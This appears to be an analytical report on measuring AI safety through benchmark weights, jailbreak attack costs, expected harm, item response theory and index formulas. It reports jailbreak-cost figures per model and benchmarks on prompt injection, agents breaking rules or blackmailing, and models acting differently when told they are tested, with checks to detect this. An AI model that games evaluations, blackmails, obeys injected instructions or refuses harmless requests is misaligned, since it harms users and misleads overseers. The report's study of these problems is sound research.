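The social event did best because it cost only about $15 per person and attracted professors, and because the Center assumed it would slightly change what people worked on for years afterwards. Without that change, nearly all of the benefit would disappear. The Center described its inputs as first guesses and warned against treating the results as a verdict. It also noted that a social event can't absorb much more money, so the figure of 29,000 doesn't mean a million dollars would buy 29,000 QARYs.

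The discount rate matters as much as the weights. The Center valued research 20 percent less for each year of delay, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence on a young field. At that rate, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, about when a student now halfway through university might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the best safety work will need more advanced models might instead value research 20 percent more for each year of delay, which would make one research year today worth only 0.23 research years eight years from now.

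For the high-school fellowship, the adjustments for time, productivity and leaving the field reduced the result from 340 QARYs per $1 million to 4.7, a factor of 72. For the conference events, they reduced it by a factor of about 14. The Center said the ranking of programmes depends on the discount rate, and that the undergraduate stipends ranked highest among the student programmes when the rate was very low.

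A QARY is also an adjusted input, so two equally able people who spend a year on the same topic each produce one QARY, even if one makes a breakthrough and the other finds nothing. The unit can help a funder choose between a workshop and a fellowship, but it can't show whether safety research has become more productive, because it doesn't measure what the research achieved. It doesn't seem to have become a standard, though similar units still appear in informal estimates of what a career in AI safety is worth.

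### What an attack costs

Safeguards can also be valued by how much it costs to defeat them. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as a method that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

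For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak (an attack that worked in every area tested), and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would probably cost more than $14,000.

This measure has advantages over a pass rate. All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, and the result is in dollars, so it doesn't depend on how someone chose to space the points on a scale. It also reflects attackers' ability to keep trying. But FAR.AI cautions that the figures show how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and that nobody would pay these prices on a market. The figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten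 times as many universal jailbreaks.

The figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, which makes it hard to use in an index. If their successors also cost "more than $14,000", we can't tell whether they have improved. An index based on $14,000 for both generations would show no change even if the true cost had risen tenfold.

We also can't assume that a safeguard that costs twice as much to defeat is twice as valuable. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 600 would spend up to $50, 390 up to $1,000, and 10 up to $100,000. Raising the cost of an attack from $24 to $58 stops 600 of them, but raising it from $2,000 to $14,000 stops nobody, because the remaining 10 would pay either amount. If those 10 are the most dangerous, though, raising the cost above $100,000 could be worth more than all the earlier increases. To turn attack costs into weights, we would need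 to know how much attackers are willing to spend and how much harm they would do.

Finding an attack can also cost far more than using it. Once someone shares a working method, the next attacker may pay almost nothing until the developer fixes the weakness. Attackers can choose their model, so, as FAR.AI points out, the security of the whole market depends largely on the weakest capable model that people can reach. If Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break, doubling another model's security may prevent little harm, even though it doubles that model's score. Attack costs measure only misuse resistance, so even a perfect estimate of them couldn't show how much honesty is worth by comparison.

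### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all kinds. It comes closest to what most funders want to know, and it can put every safety property on one scale. A property's weight is how much expected harm falls when that property improves by one unit.

The UK Statistics Authority recommends valuing a preventive public service at the cost of the treatment it could make unnecessary, multiplied by the probability that it does so. If a £200 course to help someone stop smoking reduces their chance of needing a £20,000 cancer operation by 3 percentage points, this method values the course at £600, whereas ordinary cost weights would value it at £200.

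To prevent arbitrary choices, statisticians would have to decide in advance which treatment each service prevents, and have good evidence that the service reduces the need for that treatment. The ONS has not yet been able to use the method in its healthcare figures, partly because it lacks data on how the effects of prevention programmes change over time. A safety index would also have to specify in advance which harm each safeguard prevents. Otherwise, a developer could claim that each new filter had prevented the worst imaginable disaster.

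Researchers can estimate the probability and severity of common harms such as fraud from experience, but not those of rare catastrophes, which can account for most of the total expected harm. Suppose AI misuse causes 1,000 frauds a year at $10,000 each, or $10 million. Suppose it also creates a 5 percent chance each year of a $1 billion cyberattack, which adds $50 million in expected harm, and a small chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The table shows how the total depends on that small chance. Its last two columns compare a safeguard that halves fraud with one that reduces the probability of catastrophe by a hundredth of its value.

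| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected harm from catastrophe | Share of all expected harm | Value of halving fraud | Value of reducing the catastrophe risk by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 63% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 94% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 99% | $5 million | $100 million |

The fraud safeguard is worth five times as much as the other one at the lowest probability and a twentieth as much at the highest. We can't tell from past records which row is right, because even a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of not happening in a century.

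More testing doesn't solve this. If a million test conversations produce no disaster, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. But if people have a billion such conversations a year, there could still be up to about 3,000 disasters a year.

Severity can matter even more than probability, because the average depends heavily on the worst cases. Suppose three experts agree that the damage from some kind of incident is equally likely to be above or below $1 billion, but disagree about how far it could be from that figure. A common way to describe such damage is a lognormal distribution, in which the average is

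mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. The first expert is 95 percent sure that the damage would be within a factor of 7 of the median (σ = 1), so the average is $1.6 billion. The second allows a factor of 50 (σ = 2), and the average is $7.4 billion. The third allows a factor of about 360 (σ = 3), and the average is $90 billion. All three give the same answer about a typical incident, but the third expert's weights would be 55 times the first's.

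Human extinction is the most extreme case. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, near the middle of the air-bag estimates for the median buyer, the expected loss is about $300 trillion using the superforecaster's figure and $2,400 trillion using the expert's. With either number in the index, fraud would have almost no effect on the total. The calculation also applies the value of a statistical life to a risk far larger than the small ones it was estimated from. It leaves out future generations too, and including them could multiply the result many times over, depending on how many people would have lived and whether it is a loss if they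 never exist.

One way to limit the problem is to publish separate totals for everyday and catastrophic harm. The fraud safeguard would then be worth $5 million whatever anyone believed about extinction. But a funder with one budget would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing each kind of harm.

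## What AI safety benchmarks have in common

Surveys, costs and estimates of harm supply weights from outside the test scores. The alternative is to derive the weights from the scores themselves. If models that do well on one safety test usually do well on the others, the tests may all measure one underlying quantity. An index could then estimate that quantity without anyone deciding how much honesty is worth compared with misuse resistance. Psychologists argued for general intelligence in a similar way, based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

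### From test answers to hidden traits

Item response theory works much like Zhu's capability scale for AI prices, but it uses answers to single prompts instead of scores on whole benchmarks. A model passes a prompt if it gives the kind of answer the benchmark rewards. The probability that model m passes prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty, and aⱼ is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 73 percent of the time when aⱼ is 1 and 95 percent when aⱼ is 3.

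Factor analysis takes the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks and looks for a small number of hidden traits, or latent factors, that could produce them. If there is only one factor, and two benchmarks correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate with each other at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). When the real correlations are far from such predictions, the analyst adds another factor and checks how much the fit improves.

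*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory and factor analysis to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. It used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. The factor analysis covered only the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt.

A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance in ability but fitted poorly, with an error measure of 0.32, where statisticians usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. No version met the 0.06 target, but the three-factor version passed another standard check of fit. The table shows how the benchmarks group together.

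| Benchmark | What it mainly rewards | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
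| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Contextual harm |

Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors. But some individual tests are negatively correlated. For example, models that did well on AHB tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

The factor names are only rough descriptions. Do-Not-Answer tests refusals, yet it falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by a program that searched the answers for set phrases, so the factor they share may partly reflect the scoring method. The number of factors is also uncertain, because some statistical checks support two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two.

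### Why a plain average misleads

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two measure nearly the same behaviour. Both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at about −0.7, because models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. A plain average of the three therefore combines two benchmarks that reward refusing more requests with one that penalises it.

Suppose a developer makes its model stricter, which raises its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by 10 points each and lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard by 15. The average of all three rises by 1.7 points. If we drop SORRY-Bench, which adds little new information, the average of the other two falls by 2.5 points. Whether the model appears safer therefore depends on how many similar tests researchers happened to publish.

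Reversing OR-Bench-Hard removes the conflict by making all three scores rise with strictness, but it also rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so the combined score measures strictness better and safety less well. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this, the combined score became much easier to estimate from a small sample. With 25 well-chosen prompts, the correlation between the estimated and full rankings rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

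### Tests of agents agree even less

The benchmarks above mostly test what models write. Agents are models that can also act, for example by sending emails or running code, and they have their own safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve recent models on four of these tests. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

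The four rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules least often on ODCV-Bench, but every attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it. Grok 4.20 ranked last on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but first on AgentDojo.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models with complete data resisted every attack. The AgentDojo scores are also surprising, because every attack there succeeded against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, yet these models resisted all 50 on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the models really are vulnerable, because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. But the result would look much like this if someone had recorded the AgentDojo scores backwards.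 Reversing them would change the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench from −0.53 to +0.53, and the rankings would agree much better.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of agent-safety benchmarks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks was R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless records had almost no correlation with safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). In the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two.

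The early result was probably chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation for all 18 is unstable. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. An index that took its weights from the first seven models would have relied on a correlation that probably doesn't hold in general.

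Wang and colleagues also looked for a common factor using principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. For three safety scores and two capability scores, it captured 49 percent of the variation. With so few models and scores, randomly shuffled data typically gave 34 percent. When they used ranks instead of raw scores, the share fell to 41 percent, and a standard comparison with random data gave no reason to keep any factor. They therefore do not infer that a safety factor exists, but their sample is also too small to rule one out.

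The tests disagree partly because they count different things as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm. But it was the worst at recognising harmless records, getting 4 percent right, and it resisted 32 percent of the prompt injections that produced a valid result.

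### How much of safety is capability

Other safety tests have the opposite fault, in that a model can do well on them just by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was in *Safetywashing*. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks. This component captured 71 percent of the variation, so capability looked much more like a single quantity than safety does, although the safety figures come from different models and a different method.

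They then calculated the correlation between models' scores on each safety benchmark and their capability scores. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on that benchmark.

| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
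| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely followed capability. A developer could train a bigger model, get a higher score on TruthfulQA and advertise the gain as progress in safety, which the study calls safetywashing. A measure of safety per dollar would then count the results of capability spending as safety output.

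The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while the other measure correlated at only 0.20. In the 2026 audit, R-Judge scores correlated with the same test at 0.71 when spotting safe and unsafe records counted equally, and at 0.16 when only spotting safe ones counted.

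The relationship with capability also varies by outcome and by the set of models tested. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of general and scientific knowledge. More capable models tended to complete more simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but that correlation weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 when the audit expanded to 40, and both uncertainty ranges included zero. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 with 21 models and 0.34 with 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance in 2024, but the attacks were different, so the contrast doesn't prove a change over time. Still, an adjustment for capability based on one year's models may not suit the next year's.

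Capability also leaves a lot of the variation in safety scores unexplained. The more capable models in the expanded audit avoided blackmail and leaks in anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of scenarios. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they may reflect the same narrow trait even if there is no general safety trait.

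### Controlling for capability

An index could control for capability by predicting each model's safety score from its capability and counting only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose a developer's old model scored 70 on a safety test, its new one scores 82, and the increase in capability alone predicts a score of 78. The index would count 4 of the 12 points as the result of safety work. The other 8 would probably have come from making the model more capable anyway.

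That is reasonable if the other 8 points came from capability. But the prediction is based on other models, whose developers may also have done more safety work on their most capable systems. In that case, the adjustment counts ordinary safety work as capability, and no developer gets credit for it. The adjustment can also remove too little, because the audit's two knowledge tests don't measure planning or tool use. Improvements in those skills could still be counted as safety.

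An improvement may be real even when capability causes all of it. If a more capable medical assistant makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer. An index of how safe models are should therefore count that gain, while an index of what safety work achieved should exclude it.

On tests where capable models do worse, the adjustment favors them instead. Suppose a highly capable model lacks 40 percent of the weapons knowledge in a test, while models of its capability typically lack 25 percent. A weaker model lacks 60 percent, while 65 percent is typical for its capability. Subtracting the typical figures gives adjusted scores of +15 and −5, so the highly capable model scores higher although it knows more about weapons. Its developer may well have done more to remove dangerous knowledge, but the model could still give more help to an attacker.

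### What statistical weights reward

Some composite indices take their weights from the first principal component. This avoids an argument about values, but the weights depend only on how scores vary together. In the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. If each correlates with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.72, the middle of the reported range, the first component captures about 85 percent of the variation in the three tests. It gives HarmBench and SORRY-Bench equal positive weights and OR-Bench-Hard a negative weight 93 percent as large.

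With these weights, a model that refused every request would get the highest possible score. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same calculation could instead give the highest score to a model that refused nothing. The analysis finds the main way the models differ, but somebody has to decide which direction is safer.

A property can also get no weight because it doesn't correlate with the others. Suppose an index contains four refusal tests that correlate with each other and one honesty test that correlates with none of them. The first component gives honesty a weight of zero. Adding a fifth refusal test makes refusals look even more important, although the models and the harm they could do haven't changed.

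A test that every model passes gets no weight either, because the statistics rely on differences between models. If all current models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, there are no such differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts like this, which makes sense for telling models apart. But an index that gives these refusals no weight would record no loss of safety if the next model started answering.

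*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) criticises principal-component weights because they don't reflect the values behind an index and are hard to explain. It mentions an index of product market regulation whose compilers replaced these weights with a simpler and more transparent method.

Correlations also affect indices with deliberately chosen weights. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Publications are unrelated to the other two, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. Teaching then accounts for 66 percent of the variation in the overall score and publications for only 23 percent. The three shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching matters nearly three times as much as publications.

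*Purely analytic composites* (2026) presents a way to choose weights so that each indicator's share of the variation matches its intended importance. It argues that correlations in the data shouldn't distort weights that were chosen for good reasons. But a safety index may need to keep its original weights, because they determine how much each improvement adds to the score. For example, if a dean gives standardized measures of publications and teaching equal weights, one standard deviation more of either raises a lecturer's score by the same amount, even if the two account for different shares of the variation. If the weights of a safety index represent the harm that each improvement prevents, changing them to even out the variation would misvalue the improvements.

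### Where the statistics help

These methods are most useful for checking the tests before anyone chooses weights. A correlation of 0.89 is a strong sign that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should share one weight instead of getting one each. But factor analysis can't settle every case, because it puts refusals of harmful and harmless requests on a single scale, and an index has to report the two error rates separately.

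Item response theory can also make testing much cheaper by choosing the most informative prompts. After each response, a computer updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the prompt that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such prompts were enough to estimate several benchmarks, which reduced the cost by 97 to 99 percent. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar savings on benchmarks whose prompts differ widely in discrimination, and smaller savings on the rest. Developers could therefore measure safety throughout training instead of once before release. But a short test can at best match the result of the full benchmark, so any faults in the benchmark remain.

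The same methods can show how much of a score is noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave the same models the same prompts again, the typical model's result changed on 2.8 percent of the prompts in Do-Not-Answer and 25 percent of those in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's rate was higher partly because its scorer measures how similar an answer is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. These changes may largely cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they make small samples of prompts unreliable.

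Unusual patterns of answers can also show that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every prompt and sometimes only on certain ones. A model that is cautious only on certain prompts may pass hard prompts while failing easy ones, which is unlikely at any single level of ability. A check for such patterns caught at least 80 percent of these cases but wrongly flagged 10 percent of normal models.

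The check missed most models that were cautious on every prompt, because they looked like ordinary models that happened to be strict. Comparing their ability with earlier results caught 84 percent of them. Together, the two checks caught at least 94 percent of both kinds. But all of these models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to evade the checks could be much harder to catch.

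## How the combining formula changes the ranking

Even with reliable tests and agreed weights, the formula an index uses to combine scores can alone change which model ranks first. Suppose we score three invented models from 0 to 1 on each safety property, by the share of tests they pass. For now, we treat refusal accuracy as a single score, although it contains two error rates.

| Model | Robustness | Honesty | Refusal accuracy | Misuse resistance |
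|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which pulls the result toward the low scores. A weakest-link index takes only the lowest score. With equal weights, each formula puts a different model first.

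| Formula | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of success rates | 0.810 | 0.795 | 0.750 | A |
| Geometric mean of success rates | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.750 | B |
| Lowest success rate | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.75 | C |
| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 0.190 | 0.205 | 0.250 | A |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.250 | A |

The last two rows use the same test results but count failures instead of successes, so a lower number is better. This doesn't change the ranking under the arithmetic mean, but it reverses the order of A and B under the geometric mean. An analyst who chose the geometric mean to penalise A's weak spot would reward A if they reported failures.

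### What each formula lets a model trade

The trade-off rate explains these results. It is the number of points of one property that a model can lose in exchange for one more point of another, with the index unchanged. For small changes, it equals the effect of the second property on the index divided by the effect of the first. If w stands for the weights and x for the scores, one more point of property i offsets this many points of property j:

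- arithmetic mean: wᵢ/wⱼ
- geometric mean of success rates: (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ)
- geometric mean of failure rates: (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (1 − xⱼ)/(1 − xᵢ)

The table shows how many points of robustness each model could lose for one more point of misuse resistance. This rate is the same for every model under the arithmetic mean, but depends on the model's scores under the geometric mean.

| Formula, with equal weights | A | B | C |
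|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of success rates | 2.45 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 |

The bottom row looks odd because the geometric mean responds to percentage changes in failures. Raising A's robustness score from 98 to 99 percent halves its failures on robustness, and raising its misuse score from 40 to 70 percent halves its failures on misuse, so the two improvements count equally in the formula.

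The weakest-link index has no exchange rate between properties. A's honesty could fall from 0.96 to 0.40 without changing its index, because its misuse resistance is already 0.40. C's index would fall if any property fell, but improving only one property would not raise it.

All three formulas belong to one family, the power means:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₖxₖᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. In the example, A comes first when p is above about 0.52, B when p is between −2.3 and 0.52, and C when p is below −2.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.5 therefore moves A ahead of B, though it is hard to think of a reason for that choice.

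### When a weakest-link rule fits

The choice of formula is less arbitrary if we know how failures lead to harm. Harms that happen separately to different people add up, which supports an arithmetic mean weighted by the harm from each failure. If an attack must get past several safeguards that fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if a filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the model on its own would comply with 20 percent, 2 percent succeed. The geometric mean of failure rates would rank such systems correctly. If a task is safe only when every step goes right, the success rates multiply instead.

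A weakest-link rule fits when an attacker can choose between several routes to the same harm. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in English but 60 percent in another language. An attacker who knows this will write in the other language, using a translation program if necessary, so the average of 79.5 percent overstates how well the model resists that attacker. The lowest score is the better measure, and raising the English score to 100 percent would do almost nothing to stop that attacker.

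The weakest-link rule doesn't fit honesty and misuse resistance, because they mostly prevent different harms. A misleading answer about a drug can harm a patient just as much whether or not the model helps fraudsters. Under this rule, A's developer would get no credit for correcting a million misleading answers as long as misuse resistance remained A's lowest score.

One compromise is to require a minimum score on every property before averaging. If the minimum is 0.5, A drops out and B comes first. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines a weighted geometric mean with thresholds in this way, though to measure autonomy rather than safety. But setting a threshold is also a value judgement. A model just below it fails however good its other scores are, while a model just above it can still use those scores to make up for its weakness.

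### Rankings that depend on the units

A ranking shouldn't change when the units change from pounds to kilograms. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas meet this condition. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, illustrates the problem with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 thousand tonnes. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have decreased.

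Phosphorus does about ten times as much damage per tonne as nitrogen, so we could equally well express the phosphorus as 3,060 and 3,100 thousand tonnes of nitrogen. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have increased. The geometric mean falls whichever unit we use, because multiplying one pollutant by ten multiplies the geometric mean for both years by the same factor and leaves the order of the years unchanged.

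The right formula therefore depends on what kind of scale each variable has:

| Kind of scale | Example | Formulas that keep their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| True zero, separate units | Weights of different pollutants | Geometric mean |
| Arbitrary zeros, one shared unit | Temperatures, all in Celsius or all in Fahrenheit degrees | Arithmetic mean |
| Arbitrary zeros, separate units | Temperatures on separate scales | At best, a ranking by one variable alone |
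| A mixture of the first and third kinds | Water temperature and pollutant weight | At best, a ranking by one variable alone |

Pass rates are all percentages, but their units can still change if an index divides each score by a target, as some environmental indices do. Suppose the target is 0.5 for misuse resistance and 1 for everything else. The misuse scores of A, B and C become 0.80, 1.16 and 1.50. B now has the highest arithmetic mean, at 0.940, compared with 0.938 for C and 0.910 for A. Under the weakest-link rule, C falls from first place to last, because A and B now both score 0.80. The ranking by geometric mean stays the same.

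The geometric mean loses its advantage when the measure counts failures instead of successes, because that moves the zero point. Anyone using it must first decide whether the natural zero is a model that never behaves safely or one that never fails.

Scales from item response theory are harder to combine because their zeros are arbitrary. Zhu, for example, set the zero of the capability scale at the difficulty of one science test. If honesty and misuse resistance each had a scale like this, with its own zero and unit, the ranking would depend on how those zeros and units were chosen, whatever formula combined the scales.

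The problem disappears when we know how to convert one variable into another. An index of expected harm converts every property into dollars, and switching to euros would not change its ranking.

### What happened to the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses the Human Development Index to compare countries by life expectancy, education and income. In 2010, it replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, UNDP's head of research, Rodríguez (2010), explained that an improvement in something should count for more where a country has less of it. Under the old formula, the value of better health didn't depend on how healthy people already were.

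The new formula gave a year of life far less value in poor countries than in rich ones, which few users would have expected. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised income by 52 cents would have raised the country's score. The value of a year of life differed by a factor of more than 17,000 between the richest and poorest countries, although their incomes differed by a factor of 460.

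This happened because Zimbabwe's income was very close to the level that the index counts as zero. When one of the three components is near zero, the geometric mean is also near zero, and improving the others barely raises it. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion shows that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country through health alone. Through schooling alone, it would have needed 41 years of education per person, when people lived for 47 years on average. Through income alone, it would have needed $240 a year.

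Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, so its trade-offs don't show what a life is worth. He also argued that the new formula made little difference to Africa as a whole, whose average fell from 64.1 to 62.3 percent of the world average. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) countered that the change greatly lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in Africa. The average can fall slightly while some countries' scores fall a lot. The index may not be meant to measure value, but anyone who uses it to judge whether a policy was worthwhile treats its trade-offs as values. Dividing a safety index by spending would treat that index's trade-offs the same way.

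Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. Ravallion also proposed an alternative, which *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found to have more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings. Both the trade-offs and the rankings are therefore worth checking before adopting a formula.

UNDP still uses the geometric mean but, according to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), keeps the arithmetic mean within education so that children's expected schooling can make up for adults' lack of it. The notes use Benin as an example, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. These figures imply that a year of life is worth about $340 of income under the present formula, compared with about $390 under an arithmetic mean. The choice of mean matters much less for a country whose income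 is well above the zero point.

A safety index could have the same problem if it counted an unacceptable score as zero. Under the geometric mean, one point of misuse resistance offsets 2.45 points of robustness for model A. If the index counted a misuse-resistance score of 0.35 as zero, one point would offset almost 20 points of robustness. If it counted 0.40 as zero, A's index would be zero however much its honesty improved.

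### Why stated weights differ from actual influence

In an arithmetic mean, the weights set the trade-off rates but not each property's influence on the ranking. As the dean's equally weighted index showed, correlations can change that influence, and so can differences in how much the scores vary. Paruolo and colleagues measure it as follows:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the index, and E[y | xᵢ] is its average value among countries or models with a given score on property i. Sᵢ is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if they all had the same score on that property.

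Before its formula changed, the Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of 33 percent and school enrolment 11 percent. Yet holding either one constant would have reduced the variation in the index by about 80 percent, because rich countries tend to have both high life expectancy and high enrolment. Changing the weights would have made little difference to the ranking.

Correlations can also reduce a component's influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a component called "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, compared with less than a tenth for the second. Some components of that index were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled each other out. In a 2008 university ranking, the teacher-to-student ratio had 20 percent of the weight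 but only about 9 percent of the influence.

Paruolo and colleagues also calculated which weights would give each component the influence that the index's designers had announced. For four of the five indices they tried, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so doing better on that component would have lowered the overall score.

AI safety scores probably vary much more on some properties than on others. If every model scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on robustness but between 0.05 and 0.90 on misuse resistance, an equally weighted average will rank them mostly by misuse resistance. This may be acceptable, because gains of equal size count the same on either property.

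A property can also have high influence on a ranking when the models that score best on it rank lowest. In the invented example, ranking the models by arithmetic mean reverses their ranking by misuse resistance, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.96. Paruolo's measure squares the correlation when the relationship is linear, so it would give misuse resistance an influence of 91 percent. Three models are too few for a real estimate, but the example shows why the direction of the correlation has to be reported too.

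### Refusal accuracy contains its own trade-off

We need a trade-off rate to score refusal accuracy even before we combine it with anything else. Suppose models X and Y each receive 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. X refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones, while Y refuses 90 percent and 1 percent.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average of the two success rates |
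|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4,995 | 97.0% |
| Y | 10 | 999 | 94.5% |

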